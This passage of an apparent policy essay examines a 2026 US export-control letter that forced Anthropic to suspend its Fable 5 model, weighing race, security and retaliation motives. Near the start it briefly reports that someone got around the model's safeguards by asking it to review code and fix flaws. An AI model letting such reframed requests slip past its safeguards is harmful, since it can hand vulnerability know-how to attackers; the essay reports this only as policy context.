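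The letter of 12 June was much less predictable. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce to one company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a piece of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

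### Does this refute the race frame?

The restrictions show that a government that wants to win a race does not always let its companies release models as fast as they can. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Stratfor judged that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, a serious drawback under the race frame.

But a country in a race also wants to keep its best technology from its rivals, and the letter's terms did only that. They required licences for foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and left Americans free to use both models. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners at short notice. One of the two legal grounds Mayer Brown describes was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter therefore contradicts the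 race frame less than the shutdown made it appear, although officials may well have foreseen the shutdown.

The treatment of GPT-5.6 is harder to reconcile with the race frame. OpenAI also kept the model from most American customers, which fear of foreign users alone would not require. The administration seems to have worried about what anyone might do with such a model.

Security language made this control legally easier to impose. In 2018 Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports that matter to national security, so an official who describes a model as a security risk can act the same day. The official would not have had that power if the complaint had been that Fable 5 was biased. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American statements that treated AI as a security issue and found that one of the two main ways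 of talking emphasised concrete adversaries, as the letter's legal reasoning does.

The Commerce Department still had to interpret its powers more broadly than it had before. Mayer Brown's lawyers say the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A security frame can thus help officials claim a power the law does not clearly give them.

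Strict securitisation theory fits less well, because it requires an audience to accept the claim of a threat. Anthropic obeyed the letter because it had to, not because officials had persuaded it. Commerce did not publish the letter, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that it had not gone through a review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Democrats at the hearing complained about policy being made by private letter, and that Republicans had their own doubts about the bureau.

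### Was it about Anthropic?

Some observers think the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its Claude models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials were "not that seriously spooked" by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports similar speculation and says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic.

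Comparing the two companies reveals only a little about officials' motives. Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, which is what one would expect if officials held a grudge against Anthropic. But by 26 June OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that did not cooperate, so a request may have been enough. Anthropic's assessment was that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. If so, the danger alone does not explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, but Kessler said the government had made its own assessment. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call".

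A broader interest-based account is that the administration wanted control and cared less about the reason. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the June order was not a change of heart but a continuation of the White House's familiar method of controlling access to something valuable, avoiding ordinary rulemaking and rewarding its allies in industry. That argument was about the order, not the letter, and the letter supports only part of it. Commerce did use its discretion and act in private, but it acted against one of the leading companies that such an arrangement was supposed to benefit.

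The race frame also does not easily explain how the bureau treated China. As of July 2026, the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures cited by S&P Global. A government driven by fear of Chinese AI would be unlikely to stop adding names during that period. A realist would point to the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in autumn 2025.

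Companies now comply with the voluntary system partly because they remember what happened in June. Kessler told the committee that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result involuntary preapproval in practice. Its writer had already said so when Trump signed the order, before either company had limited a release. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress reaches much the same conclusion, but thinks another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

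It is unclear from this episode whether officials mainly feared hackers, China or a company that had defied them, and the evidence that could separate these motives is still secret. Officials finished the framework for early access in August, but it was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and in October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). There would be a better test if a company on good terms with the White House released a model with the same weakness. If that model stayed on sale, it would be much harder to believe that officials had acted mainly out of fear of hackers.
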